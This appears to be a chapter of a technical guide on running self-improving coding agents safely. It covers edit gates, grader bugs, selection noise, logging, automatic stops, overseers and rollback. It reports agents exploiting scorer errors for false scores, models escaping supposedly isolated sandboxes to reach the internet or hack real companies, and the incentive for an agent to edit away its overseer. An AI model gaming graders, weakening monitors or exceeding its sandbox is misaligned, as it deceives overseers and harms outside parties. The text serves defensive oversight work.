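Ganesan has reported one decision by this gate. The edit came from a consolidation pass, a procedure that reviews old runs and turns their lessons into playbook entries. It covered 16 runs on three research problems and produced four pieces of advice:

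- list the approaches that earlier notes have already tried, and choose another
- do not count a faster search on a substitute measure as progress unless it also raises the real score
- try a restricted family of solutions for about a minute before spending much time on it
- look for the supplied checking tool and use it for exact scores.

The gate tested the new playbook on small programming tasks. The seen tasks were reading a common table format, finding a short route through a set of points, and colouring a graph. The held-out tasks were merging overlapping intervals and packing items into bins.

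| Check | Incumbent | Edited version | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen tasks | 0.927 | 0.944 | At least 0.897 | Pass |
| Held-out tasks | 1.000 | 1.000 | At least 0.970 | Pass |
| Cost | $2.72 | $5.50 | At most $4.08 | Fail |

The gate rejected the edit because it raised the cost to 2.02 times the incumbent's. The advice had led the agent to run more experiments, and the score rose by 0.017. Ganesan considers it a policy question whether such a gain would be worth the money, and adds that this one is within the noise because each task ran only once. If the score is a plain average over the three seen tasks, a change of 0.1 on one of them would move it by 0.033, about twice the reported gain.

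The held-out tasks contributed little to the decision because both versions scored perfectly on them. They could have shown a loss but not an improvement. The tasks may also have been a poor test of the edit. Its advice came from long mathematical searches, where a one-minute trial can save an hour, but it helps little with a program that reads a table. A gate needs some tasks of the kind an edit is meant to improve and others that show whether it does harm elsewhere.

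The decision shows little more than that the cost check works as designed. The consolidation pass wrote the edit, and the meta agent proposed nothing in that session or in an earlier trial run. The gate has therefore never accepted an edit or tested a successful meta-edit, and there is no evidence on how many harmful edits it would let through. The only account of the gate is a preprint by a single author, who built the system and ran all the tests himself.

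### False scores from a fixed grader

In the Infinity Machine's research runs, agents gained false scores four times by using errors they found in the scorer, without changing it. These agents were solving research problems, not editing themselves, but a scorer with similar errors would also mislead a self-improvement loop.

| Task | What the agent submitted | Error in the scorer | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
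| Build the smallest model that adds two ten-digit numbers | A "one-parameter" model with four more weights written into the code as constants | It ignored constants | Constants that act as weights now count, which gives five parameters |
| Find a larger quantum error-correcting code on seven qubits | An invalid code of size 25, which scored 0.8127, while the valid code of size 24 scored 0.80 | It gave partial credit to codes that were far from valid | Partial credit starts much closer to a valid code |
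| Find planets from dips in starlight | "Planets" that dimmed their stars by 500–1,200%, and about 90 easily found double stars | It had no check for impossible dips | Physical limits and tests for instrument faults |
| The same search, after that correction | 240 single dips and 39 pairs of dips | It put no cap on credit for these two classes | Caps, and at least three dips for a planet |

In the planet search, hidden data did not prevent the problem. The system scored each catalogue on data the agents could see and on later observations they could not. The faulty program had inflated both scores for one catalogue. When Ganesan rescored it with the corrected program, the visible score fell from 94.5 to 30.5 and the hidden score from 77.5 to 21.75.

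Of 104 recorded runs, 39 beat their starting solution, but eight of those gained at least partly from errors in a scorer that Ganesan later corrected. The limit on large gains would help little, since the invalid quantum code beat the valid one by only 0.0127.

In two of the four cases, the agents had described the trick in their reports before Ganesan noticed it in the scores. One listed the constants as a risk when he asked for points a reviewer might criticise. Another wrote in its notebook that uncapped classes offered extra credit. Reading the notes behind a new best score takes little effort and can reveal such tricks, although it depends on the agent disclosing what it did.

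Testing the scorer on cases with known answers is more reliable. The final planet scorer accepted 47 of 60 known planet candidates from one catalogue and 30 of 49 known planets from another, and rejected all 80 invented signals. Whenever a team corrects a grader, it also has to regrade the incumbent and the archive, because scores from different graders are not comparable. Ganesan now stores the raw output of his scoring programs so he can correct a scale without running them again.

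#### A score that pointed the wrong way

In another run, an agent chose the research problem and wrote the scoring program itself. The problem was to build a sorting network for 31 inputs, which is a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any 31 numbers in order. Fewer comparisons are better, and the record is 180. The agent meant to give 0 points for 186 comparisons and 1 point for 175, but it entered the two ends of the scale in the wrong order. So a poor network with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record scored 0.455, and a new record of 179 would have scored 0.364.

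None of the system's checks caught this. The kernel confirmed that the program counted comparisons correctly and rejected invalid networks. A second agent tried and failed to fool the program with 23 invalid files, but it assumed the scale ran in the intended direction. An independent checker confirmed the final network without looking at the score. The agent that wrote the report noticed two conflicting figures for the record, 0.545 and 0.4545, but did not work out why they differed. The error had no effect, because no agent found a network with 179 comparisons. If one had, the system would have treated it as a setback and left it out of the report.

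The kernel could have found the mistake by checking that shorter networks scored higher, since its test cases already included valid networks with 180, 181 and 186 comparisons. Ganesan had made the same mistake himself on a chip-design task, so it is not unique to AI agents. For the bug-fixing agent, a team can grade three dummy versions before the first cycle: one that submits the programmers' fixes, one that submits half of them, and one that changes nothing. If their scores don't rank in that order, the grader is wrong.

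### Selection by luck

A correct grader can also mislead if the team uses it to pick the best of many versions. Suppose a run produces 80 versions that are all equally good, each with a true success rate of 50%, and the grader tests each one on 100 tasks. Chance alone spreads their scores with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05$$

or 5 percentage points. The highest of 80 independent results is on average about 2.43 standard deviations above the true value. The best version will therefore score about 62%, and it will seem to have gained 12 points although no version has improved. In about 3% of such runs, at least one version will even reach 67%.

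This assumes that the versions succeed and fail independently. Real versions share most of their code and often solve the same tasks, which narrows the spread. But a gap remains, and it grows with the number of versions. With only ten versions, the best would appear about 8 points better than it is.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) describe in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* how an agent that chooses its own modifications on limited evidence adds a layer of selection to ordinary learning. This layer can itself overfit, or adapt to accidents of the test data. In one of their examples, a learner fits a curve to data and may add a term to its formula whenever this improves the result. Each addition looks useful, but without a limit the formula can eventually fit any set of points, including pure noise.

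They prove that a learner keeps its guarantee of doing well on new data, whatever the source, only if there is a fixed limit on the variety of patterns its modifications could let it fit. From this they derive the rule that an edit must improve the result on independent validation data by a set margin and keep the learner's complexity below a cap that depends on the amount of data.

The Infinity Machine's gate is more lenient because it requires no margin and tolerates a small loss. That suits keeping useful variety, but not deciding that an edit is an improvement. But the theorem doesn't supply a number for the gate, because it assumes independent data from an unchanging source and there is no standard way to measure the complexity of a scaffold around a language model. The requirement that validation data play no part in the selection is easier to apply.

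#### Repeated runs and fresh tasks

Language models' answers vary between runs, so the same version may solve a bug once and fail the next time. Averaging repeated runs reduces the effect of luck. If every task in the example were a coin toss on each run, running the same 100 tasks five times would reduce the winner's false lead from 12 points to about 5.

Rerunning the same tasks doesn't correct the score of a version that happens to suit them. Suppose each of the 80 versions reliably solves its own half of all bugs, and the winner's half happens to include 62 of the 100 in the test. It will solve the same 62 every time. Only fresh tasks will show that its true rate is 50%. They also correct for lucky answers, since luck on an old task doesn't carry over to a new one.

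Repeating everything for all 80 versions would take a lot of compute. Testing each version once, running the best five on 100 new tasks, and choosing a winner would take less. But choosing the winner is another selection, so even if the five are equally good, the winner will look about 6 points better than it is. The final estimate has to come from tasks that nobody has used to choose anything.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the DGM, produced a smaller gain on new tasks than on the tasks that guided its search. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) report in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that its best agent solved 61.4% of the 500 tasks that guided the search, compared with 53.2% for the initial agent. On 207 tasks that the search had not used, from a related benchmark, the figures were 40.1% and 34.8%. The gain fell from 8.2 percentage points on the first set to 5.3 points, or 11 tasks,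 on the second. Part of the drop may have occurred because the search selected an agent that got lucky on the first set, but the new tasks were also harder, and a gain of 11 tasks is itself uncertain.

The gate's hidden tasks need the same care. The agent never sees them, but each decision to accept an edit depends on them. After dozens of edits, the surviving versions are partly those that happened to do well on these tasks, so the tasks are no longer held-out tests in the strict sense. For the bug-fixing agent, the team has 164 bugs for the search and 82 in reserve. It could split the 164, giving 104 to the agent and using 60 in the gate, and leave the 82 untouched until the end. Even then, if the final version solves about half of the 82, the margin of error is about 11 points either way.

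With 60 bugs, an allowance of 0.03 would be too strict. Two equally good versions with a 50% success rate will often differ by several bugs, and the gate would reject a harmless edit about 39% of the time if their results were independent. If the two versions had the same result on 80% of the bugs, the gate would still reject the edit about a third of the time. Reducing that rate to 5% with independent results would take about 1,500 bugs. It is more practical to grade the incumbent ten times before the experiment and set the allowance based on how much its score varies. A wider allowance lets more small losses through, which is another reason to compare the latest version regularly with the founder.

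### Judging a meta-edit by its descendants

The team may learn nothing about a meta-edit from a score on today's tasks. The Infinity Machine's gate would pass the invoice agent's five-failures rule as neutral, because the gate tests how well a new version works, not how well it makes further changes. To judge the edit, the team has to look at what the edited meta agent produces next.

Wang and colleagues measured how poorly a version's own score predicts this. After each search had finished, they took every version with descendants and recorded the highest score among those descendants. They then compared it with the figure that the search had used to choose parents. The DGM and SICA, another self-improving coding agent, use a version's own results. The Huxley-Gödel Machine pools the results of the version and all its descendants:

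$$\text{estimate} = \frac{\text{tasks solved by the version and its descendants}}{\text{tasks attempted by the version and its descendants}}$$

| Basis for choosing parents | Correlation on SWE-bench | Correlation on Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Own score (DGM) | 0.285 | 0.383 |
| Own score (SICA) | 0.444 | 0.274 |
| Pooled results (Huxley-Gödel Machine) | 0.778 | 0.626 |

A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would mean none. These figures give more weight to versions with more tests. Without the weighting, the advantage on SWE-bench is much smaller, at 0.512 compared with 0.406 and 0.444. Wang and colleagues avoided circularity by leaving the branch with the best descendant out of the pooled estimate. But a version with many descendants has more chances of a high score, so the comparison also favors versions that the search happened to use often. The safest reading is that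 a version's own score predicts its descendants' performance only weakly, and that pooled results predict it better.

Counting a version's children can change which version is chosen as a parent. Suppose version A solves 30 of 60 tasks, and its three children together solve another 30 of 60. Version B solves 24 of 60, but its three children together solve 48 of 60. A scores higher on its own, 50% compared with 40%. With the children included, A stays at 50% and B rises to 60%, so B is the more promising parent.

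Zhang and colleagues used another measure when they chose agents to transfer to a new task. For a version $i$ with score $\alpha_i$ and a set of descendants $D(i)$, they calculated

$$G(i) = \frac{1}{|D(i)|}\sum_{j\in D(i)} (\alpha_j-\alpha_i)\,0.6^{\,d(i,j)}$$

where $d(i,j)$ is the number of generations between the two. A child that gains 0.10 contributes 0.06 to the sum, and a grandchild that gains 0.20 contributes 0.072. The discount reflects the fact that later edits deserve some of the credit for a distant descendant. They considered only versions with at least three descendants, to reduce noise.

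This measure subtracts the version's own score, so a version that was unlucky in its own test will appear to have excellent descendants and may be selected because of that luck. The pooled estimate subtracts nothing, so it is less vulnerable to this problem, but it is also less informative about how much a version's meta agent added.

#### What a descendant test costs

In an archive search, pooling descendants' results requires no extra testing, because the grader tests the descendants anyway. But these results come too late for a gate, which must accept or reject an edit before its descendants exist. The alternative is a trial in which the launcher gives the old and new meta agents the same task agent and the same budget, lets each produce a number of children, and compares the children.

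*Hyperagents* reports that one self-edit used about 0.33 million tokens on average, and grading one version on 100 mathematics solutions used about 0.11 million. A test of one meta agent with 50 children, as in the transfer experiment, therefore uses about 22 million tokens, or 200 times as much as grading a single version. The researchers repeated this test five times for each condition.

The meta agents in the transfer experiment differed so much that five runs were enough to tell them apart. Most meta-edits will have smaller effects. Suppose the children's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and an edit raises their average by 3. The trial would need about 175 children from each meta agent, and about 154 million tokens in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect at the usual 5% significance level. With ten children from each, it would use about 9 million tokens and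 reliably detect only differences of 12 points or more. A small trial can show that a meta agent has stopped working properly, but not that it has become slightly worse.

A gate can reduce the number of trials by requiring them only for edits to the meta agent's files. This works in systems like *Hyperagents*, where those files are separate. In the DGM, any change to a shared tool may be a meta-edit, so the team would have to run a trial for nearly every edit or rely on pooled results.

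The team should treat an edit that passes a small trial as provisional and keep using the old meta agent to make some of the new versions. The launcher can record which meta agent made each version, so the team can compare the two as results accumulate. A slight decline that was undetectable with ten versions may become visible after a few hundred.

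## Stopping a run and rolling back a faulty edit

A faulty edit can pass its tests and go unnoticed for a hundred versions. Once the team discovers it, they have to stop the run, find everything the edit has affected, and choose an older version that still works. All of this depends on records that the agent could not have altered.

### What to log

For the bug-fixing agent, five records cover most of what an investigator would need.

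| Record | Who writes it | What each entry holds |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes | The launcher, which compares the workspace before and after each edit | The full difference, the parent, the meta agent that made the edit, and every archive file it read |
| Tool calls | A recorder inside the microVM, under an administrator account that the agent cannot use | The command, its start and end times, and whether it succeeded |
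| Blocked requests | The host's firewall | The time, the sandbox, and the address it tried to reach |
| Spending | The broker | The cost of each model call and the running total |
| Scores | The grader | The result of every test, and which tests, model and package set were in force |

Each recorder should immediately send its entries to a separate machine that accepts new entries but no changes or deletions. If code in the sandbox takes over the administrator account, it can forge later tool-call entries but can't alter those already sent. Numbering the entries makes it possible to see if any are missing.

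### Events that stop a run

Most limits need no alarm. When a version uses up its hour or its $4, the launcher ends that environment and the search goes on. A few events suggest that the sandbox or its records may no longer work, and these should freeze the whole run without waiting for a person:

- traffic from a sandbox reaches any address other than the broker's
- a file in the fixed part no longer matches its checksum
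- the model provider bills more than the broker has counted, so somebody may be using the key elsewhere
- a recorder falls silent, or its numbering skips
- one version tries many different addresses, or several unrelated versions try the same forbidden one.

A single blocked request is weaker evidence, since an agent may only be trying to download a library. It needs a log entry and a review the same day. A sudden jump in score involves one version, so the gate can hold that version for review while the others continue.

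Automatic stops will sometimes be wrong, but a mistaken stop does little harm in a sandbox because no customer is waiting for the agent. Three false alarms with two-hour delays would add six hours to a 96-hour run, or about 6%.

Replaying old cases is a good way to tune the less clear-cut rules. In a post on the safety of long-running models, OpenAI describes rerunning a small set of internal environments in which a model had misbehaved, with a new monitoring system in place. The system caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be low-severity. In one missed case, the model found that a resource had disappeared and began logging in to other live machines without a good reason. It also tried and failed to log in to other employees' machines. Such behaviour may be minor on a company network where the model has legitimate work to do, but it should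 end the run in a sandbox with one permitted connection.

### The overseer in SICA

Fixed rules do not catch an agent that stays within every limit but makes no progress. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes a system, SICA, that uses a second language model, called the overseer, to catch such agents. SICA raised its score on 50 SWE-bench tasks from 17% to 53% over 15 rounds of editing its own code.

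The overseer runs in its own thread and checks on the agent every 30 seconds by default, and whenever a key event occurs. It reads a tree that shows which agent called which helper, along with their messages, tool calls and results. It then fills in a form that covers whether the agent is making progress, whether it is looping, and whether to intervene. It can insert a message into the agent's context or cancel the agent. Its prompt requires it to warn an agent at least once before cancelling it, and to explain the cancellation to the agent that assigned the work. In a sample judgement, it cancels a helper that kept looping while trying to install a program and had not responded to an earlier warning.

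One instruction in the prompt applies only to self-editing. If an agent rewrites a tool and then tries to test it by calling it, the overseer must step in immediately and tell the agent to start a fresh copy of itself or write a separate test script. The running process presumably still has the old code in memory, so the call would not test the edit.

As a safety control, this overseer has a serious weakness, because Robeyns and colleagues left it open to the agent's edits. SICA also has a mild incentive to weaken it. The system picks its next parent by a formula that gives the benchmark score a weight of 0.5 and the cost per problem, measured against a $10 maximum, a weight of 0.25. If the overseer's calls count towards that cost and come to $0.20 per problem, removing the overseer would add

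$$0.25\times\frac{0.20}{10}=0.005$$

to the version's rating, as much as one extra percentage point on the benchmark. No malice is needed for such an edit. It would look like a saving.

The paper does not report how often the overseer caught a real problem or cancelled healthy work. It suggests that the overseer could use a different model from the agent's, which would make the two less likely to share a blind spot. A team that wants an overseer should run it in the fixed part, on the recorder's log, with its own budget. The overseer should be able to stop a run but not to override a fixed rule's stop, because it reads text the agent wrote, which could mislead it. SICA also has a fixed rule, a timeout that cancels any attempt at a benchmark problem after 300 seconds.

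### The gap between alert and stop

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training reached the public internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated from it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*, a Bloomberg report based on OpenAI's own post of 25 September, says that the agent sent at least 20 queries to an outside chatbot, including "What is the capital of France". A human reviewer acknowledged an alert within three minutes. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and stopping it by hand took more than two hours.

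Other accounts differ slightly on the timing. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), the alert came 15 minutes after the breach, and the run ended two and a half hours after that. According to Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026), the agent was online for two and a half hours.

OpenAI had set itself a stricter limit a month earlier. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's new monitoring tools were to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting anything concerning. If staff could not show within another 30 minutes that the alert was false, they were to pause the run immediately. By Forkast's figures, the alert came well within its deadline, and staff following the rule would have paused the run by about 45 minutes after the breach. The run ended two hours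 later than that, at about 165 minutes.

People can respond faster than that. OpenAI's account of evaluations by outside testers describes a case from 28 July in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, noticed unusual data transfers from one of its own evaluations. It stopped the related runs, isolated the machines and contained the activity within roughly an hour. OpenAI was much slower before the attack on Hugging Face in July. A monitoring tool had alerted it on 27 June, one of several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

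In the passages India.com quotes in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions*, OpenAI says its safety case assumed that the model had no way onto the live internet and that monitoring would catch it if it found one. Monitoring did detect the breach, but the step from detecting it to ending the run failed. A safety case that covers only detection leaves out that step.

#### A run that ends unless something renews it

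An automatic stop that relies on sending a command fails if the command never arrives. The team can avoid this by requiring a regular signal for the run to continue. Every minute, a watchdog on a separate machine renews each sandbox's permission to run for the next five minutes, unless one of the stop events has occurred. If one occurs or the watchdog crashes, the renewals stop and the permission expires within five minutes.

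Two separate programs should then act on the missing renewal. The broker refuses further model calls, so the agent cannot plan anything new. The host cuts the network and freezes the microVM, because programs the agent has already started would otherwise keep running. Freezing the microVM, unlike destroying it, also preserves its memory for investigators. If either program fails, the other still limits the damage. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* similarly concludes from the July attack that controls for prevention, detection and mitigation must be robust and independent of one another.

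The run stops automatically, and a person then decides whether to restart it. In the bug-fixing experiment, a 165-minute delay in stopping would leave time for about six more edits or evaluations at the Mendel Gödel Machine's pace, and each could carry the fault further into the archive.

#### What OpenAI has changed since

OpenAI stopped the affected run and said it would not resume training that model, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour. It also paused all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, notes that the upgrades made after the July attack had proved insufficient.

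Training resumed on 1 October. In a 23 October statement, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI says that frontier models now train in an offline copy of the web. It also says that its own agents must now attack the environment extensively before it decides whether training can proceed securely. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* adds that the company has fixed flaws in several virtual machines and extended its monitoring to spot agents that try to collaborate.

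Neither the statement nor Engadget's report mentions the automatic stop. OpenAI may well have fixed it, but the published changes mostly concern containing agents and detecting escapes.

### Experiments on persistence and recovery

After a run stops, the launcher needs a rule for choosing which version to run next. The best evidence on such rules comes from *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, in which Zhang and colleagues had language models repeatedly edit small permission-checking programs.

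Each program handles a stream of requests, and the permissions change between requests. The four kinds of task are reading data under a session's permissions, writing files only inside an allowed folder, using tools under a limited approval, and acting on a simulated user's consent. A full permission check uses ten to twelve units, and the action itself uses one. The editing model usually had instructions to use fewer units while obeying every permission rule, so the obvious way to do that was to check less often.

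The test environment recorded each protected action itself, so a program could not hide one by leaving it out of its output. A program counted as unsafe if it took any action without permission. To count as fully correct, it also had to complete all the permitted work, so it could not qualify by refusing everything.

In each generation, the editor produced two new versions. Let $w_{g-1}$ be the incumbent at the start of generation $g$, and let $A_g$ be those of the three programs (the incumbent and the two new versions) that pass the current tests. The most common rule for choosing what runs next, which the paper calls the keep rule, is

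$$w_g=\begin{cases}\text{the best-ranked program in } A_g, & \text{if any program passes}\\ w_{g-1}, & \text{if none passes}\end{cases}$$

The second line is less cautious than it looks. It rejects every doubtful edit, but it also keeps the incumbent running when all three programs fail, including the incumbent itself.

#### How a cached permission becomes unsafe

In the earlier example of a stored permission, suppose a manager gives a colleague access to some records, and the colleague passes that access to the program through an access token. The founder runs a full check before each request, while the edited version runs it once and then checks only the token's version number.

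For this task, the paper counts a full check as 12 units, reading the version number as 1, and the action as 1. The founder uses $10\times(12+1)=130$ units for ten permitted requests. The edited version uses 14 for the first request and 2 for each of the other nine, or 32 in total. It passes every test because, under the rules so far, nobody could withdraw access without changing the token.

Then the service starts to let people withdraw access further up the chain. After the sixth request, the manager withdraws the colleague's access.

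| Requests | Token's version number | Founder | Edited version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | Checks and acts | Checks, stores the answer and acts |
| 2–6 | 7 | Checks and acts | Sees the same number and acts |
| 7–10 | Still 7 | Checks and refuses | Sees the same number and acts without permission |

Zhang and colleagues recorded nearly this case in a run that used the DGM's own code for managing its archive. The faulty program came from the third edit and had a stored score of 0.108, but its score under the new rules was zero. The archive also contained correct programs from the ninth and thirteenth edits. Because the system selected programs by their stored scores, it kept returning the faulty one up to the hundredth edit. When the researchers refreshed the scores, the system immediately switched to the program from the thirteenth edit, before the editor had written any new code.

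Correct programs are often at a disadvantage in such a ranking because they use more resources. In a recorded consent task with four requests, the user withdrew consent after the second. The faulty program asked for consent once and acted four times, using 16 units, while the repaired program used 50 units because it asked four times, though it acted only twice.

#### Old scores and new conditions

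In the first large experiment, three models (Qwen3 Coder, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) produced 72 histories. After four generations with full testing, the researchers introduced a rule that none of the earlier tests had covered. Every founder was still correct, but 22 of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised were now unsafe. Sonnet's programs tended to leave permitted work undone instead, while Qwen's stayed correct.

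The researchers then continued each history for six generations with an archive and varied whether the launcher retested the parent of the next edit, the deployed program, or both. Independent tests combined events in ways the ordinary tests did not.

| What the launcher retests | Unsafe deployed states, out of 432 | Unsafe at the end, out of 72 | Unsafe at the end on independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
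| Nothing | 132 | 22 | 23 |
| Parent only | 132 | 22 | 23 |
| Deployed program only | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Retesting only the parent did not change which version ran. In 123 of the 132 unsafe cases, the editor had just produced a new version that passed the current tests, but the launcher still chose the old one because of its score. Retesting the deployed program required about 23% more tests per history, a modest increase.

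The second experiment tested whether existing search systems have the same problem. It used OpenEvolve, an open-source program for evolving code, and the DGM's code for choosing parents and updating its archive. In 22 of 48 histories, old scores kept an unsafe program in place through 100 edits, even though every affected archive contained a correct one. All 22 came from GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sonnet's histories had the same fault on a separate task with a real permission engine. The more general cause is that these systems store a score without the conditions under which it was true, so the grader's log needs to record those conditions.

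Refreshing the scores made all 48 histories fully correct on the original tests after 60 edits. On the independent tests, three were still unsafe and two others failed to do permitted work. With old scores, 25 were unsafe and only six were fully correct.

In one of the three remaining faults, the program stored a separate answer for each request but only one version number for all of them. After a permission changed, a check for request A updated the number, so the old answer for request B looked current. The original tests missed this because they never mixed requests in this order. Later edits can also make a correct program unsafe. In a longer run, the selected program was correct after 20 edits, unsafe after 63, correct after 68 and unsafe again after 93, each time with different code.

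#### When every candidate fails

To test the second line of the keep rule, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet the same 42 unsafe programs to repair. Both new versions failed in six of GPT's first attempts and eight of Sonnet's. In all 14 cases, returning to the founder restored safety and keeping the incumbent did not.

The percentages follow almost by logic, since a failed program left in place still fails and the founders were correct by design. The useful finding is that strong editors got into this situation in one case out of six. A weaker editor can stay there for a long time. Another set of runs had 346 unsafe states after full testing began. In every one, the tests had rejected all three programs while the same faulty code kept running. All but one of these states came from Qwen.

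A better editor shortens the period of danger but doesn't eliminate it. Over six generations from the same 42 failures, GPT and Sonnet repaired nearly all of them, but 7 and 13 of their 252 selected programs, respectively, were still faulty. When the run returned to the founder after each failed generation, none of the selected programs were faulty.

The outcome also depends on which code the editor tries to repair. When the three models that had written the failed programs (Devstral 2, GLM 4.7 Flash and Qwen3 Coder) edited those programs, 14 of 42 histories were still unsafe at the end, compared with one when they edited the founder. GPT and Sonnet did about equally well whichever code they edited.

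The last version that passed the old tests is a poor fallback. When the new permission rule came in, 20 of 72 such versions were unsafe and 15 had other errors, so nearly half were wrong choices. Sometimes no version passes, as in 24 histories where the researchers introduced a requirement that even the founder failed. All 24 produced a correct program within two generations, and a launcher that paused until then took no unauthorised action.

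In the main study of 288 histories, rolling back to a retested earlier version whenever necessary left every final program fully correct and still 43.5% cheaper to run than the program it started from. Always building on the latest version, with lighter testing at first, saved 60.9%, but a third of those programs were not fully correct. These figures exclude the cost of testing, which exceeds the savings if a program is used only briefly.

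#### From permission checks to meta-edits

In these experiments, the editor was always a fixed language model with fixed instructions, and only the program it edited changed. Applying the results to meta-edits is therefore an inference, and Zhang and colleagues leave editors that also evolve to later work. They also assume that the founder and the tests are correct. In a separate trial with airline and retail conversations, they found no clear sign that repeated editing made unauthorised actions more common, so the problem may be rarer in other kinds of work.

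The inference about stored scores seems safe, because a launcher that ranks meta agents by old results would make the same mistake. Recovery is more doubtful. The 24 histories without a valid program recovered quickly because a competent editor could still write the repair, but if the fault is in the meta agent, the editor itself is broken. Retesting also has to include the children the meta agent produces, as with any meta-edit.

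### A rollback procedure

The following procedure applies these results to the bug-fixing agent.

1. **Stop.** Freeze all sandboxes, cancel their run tokens, and copy the logs and the archive to a machine that no agent can read.
2. **Find the first faulty edit.** The version that set off the alarm may have inherited the fault. Write a test that exposes it, then run the test on an ancestor halfway back, and keep halving the remaining stretch. For a line of 32 versions, this takes five tests, provided that the fault persisted once it had appeared.
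3. **Quarantine** that edit and everything that descends from it.
4. **Clear** the memory files, saved skills and tools that the quarantined versions wrote.
5. **Retest the fallback.** Add the new test to the gate, mark all earlier scores as out of date, and test the remaining versions under the current model, packages and rules, starting with the newest and ending with the founder. The first one that passes becomes the incumbent.
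6. **Pause** if none passes, and let the agent propose repairs without putting any of them into use until one does.

#### How far the quarantine reaches

Parentage alone does not show how far a fault has spread. When an agent in the Mendel Gödel Machine learns from another family's log, Liu and colleagues file the result only under the family of the agent that they edited. The launcher's record of what each edit read fills this gap. If $S(v)$ is the set of versions whose code, logs, notes or tools went into making version $v$, the quarantine starts with the faulty version $f$ and grows until nothing more is added:

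$$Q_0=\{f\},\qquad Q_{k+1}=Q_k\cup\{v : S(v)\cap Q_k\neq\varnothing\}$$

Suppose version 31 is faulty. Its children are 38 and 44, and 44 has a child, 52. Version 57 is in another family, but the meta agent that made it had read the log of 44, and 57 has a child, 63. A quarantine based only on parentage would cover four versions (31, 38, 44 and 52), while one based on the full record also covers 57 and 63.

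This rule can quarantine almost every version. SICA's agent looks through the whole archive before each edit, so every version after a faulty one depends on it. SICA's run of 15 rounds cost about $7,000. If a fault in round 6 were discovered at the end, ten rounds would be quarantined, or about $4,700 of work at the average cost per round. A team can reduce the loss by treating the two kinds of link differently. Versions that inherited the faulty code stay in quarantine unless a person has confirmed that a later edit removed it. Versions that only read the faulty version's logs or notes can return once they pass the new test and somebody has read their edits.

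#### Memory, tools and the next editor

Clearing the memory is necessary because a rejected idea can still influence an agent that reads about it. Robeyns and colleagues kept failed versions in SICA's archive, in principle as examples of what not to do. They found that early ideas heavily influenced later ones, and that a poor first suggestion often lowered the quality of those that followed. The investigators need the failed version, but the next meta agent doesn't. The launcher should restore the memory file from a copy made before the faulty edit, since an agent that cleans its own memory may keep the wrong lines. Restoring the copy also deletes any useful notes written since then, which a person can put back.

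If the faulty edit was a meta-edit, the launcher must return to an earlier meta agent as well as an earlier task agent. The founder's meta agent is the safest choice for the first repairs, although it may be slow. The team can let it make ten children, compare them with ten from the newest meta agent outside the quarantine, and keep the newer agent only if its children are no worse. Because this trial is small, the launcher should keep using both agents for a while.

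If an experiment has no production credentials, a rollback can restore nearly everything the faulty edit changed. The exceptions are the money spent on model calls and the text those calls sent to the provider.

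## Testing the sandbox with planted faults

A rollback can restore nearly everything only if the sandbox was closed during the run. In 2026, four leading AI companies learned that security tests they had believed were offline had a working internet connection.

Anthropic's statement *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the live systems of three real organisations. Their task was to find hidden text on a fictional company's network. Anthropic had told them in the prompt that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside company whose test environments it used, knew this. Anthropic found the cases by searching 141,006 old runs after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The two affected organisations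 that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything either.

Meta confirmed a similar case on 5 August, according to a CNN report that Willison (2026) quotes. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) carries a statement in which Meta also attributed the open connection to a misconfiguration by Irregular. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites an unnamed source as saying that the model changed the other company's internal systems.

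Google disclosed similar incidents in September. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Google's Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, and that Irregular traced this to the same issue. Heather Adkins, Google's head of security engineering, said the model had stopped in all three cases. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google saw no need to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended.

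That defence is weak, because Gemini stopped only after it had got in. A model's restraint is also a poor substitute for a closed connection. One of Anthropic's models stopped by itself once it realised its target was real, but when Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it carried on with the attack in most reruns.

All these cases, and one that OpenAI disclosed, come from a single supplier's tests, so they do not show how common misconfigured sandboxes are. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) provides better evidence of that. Anthropic searched the transcripts of its recent internal evaluations and found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, although none had led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

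### Why normal runs do not reveal an open connection

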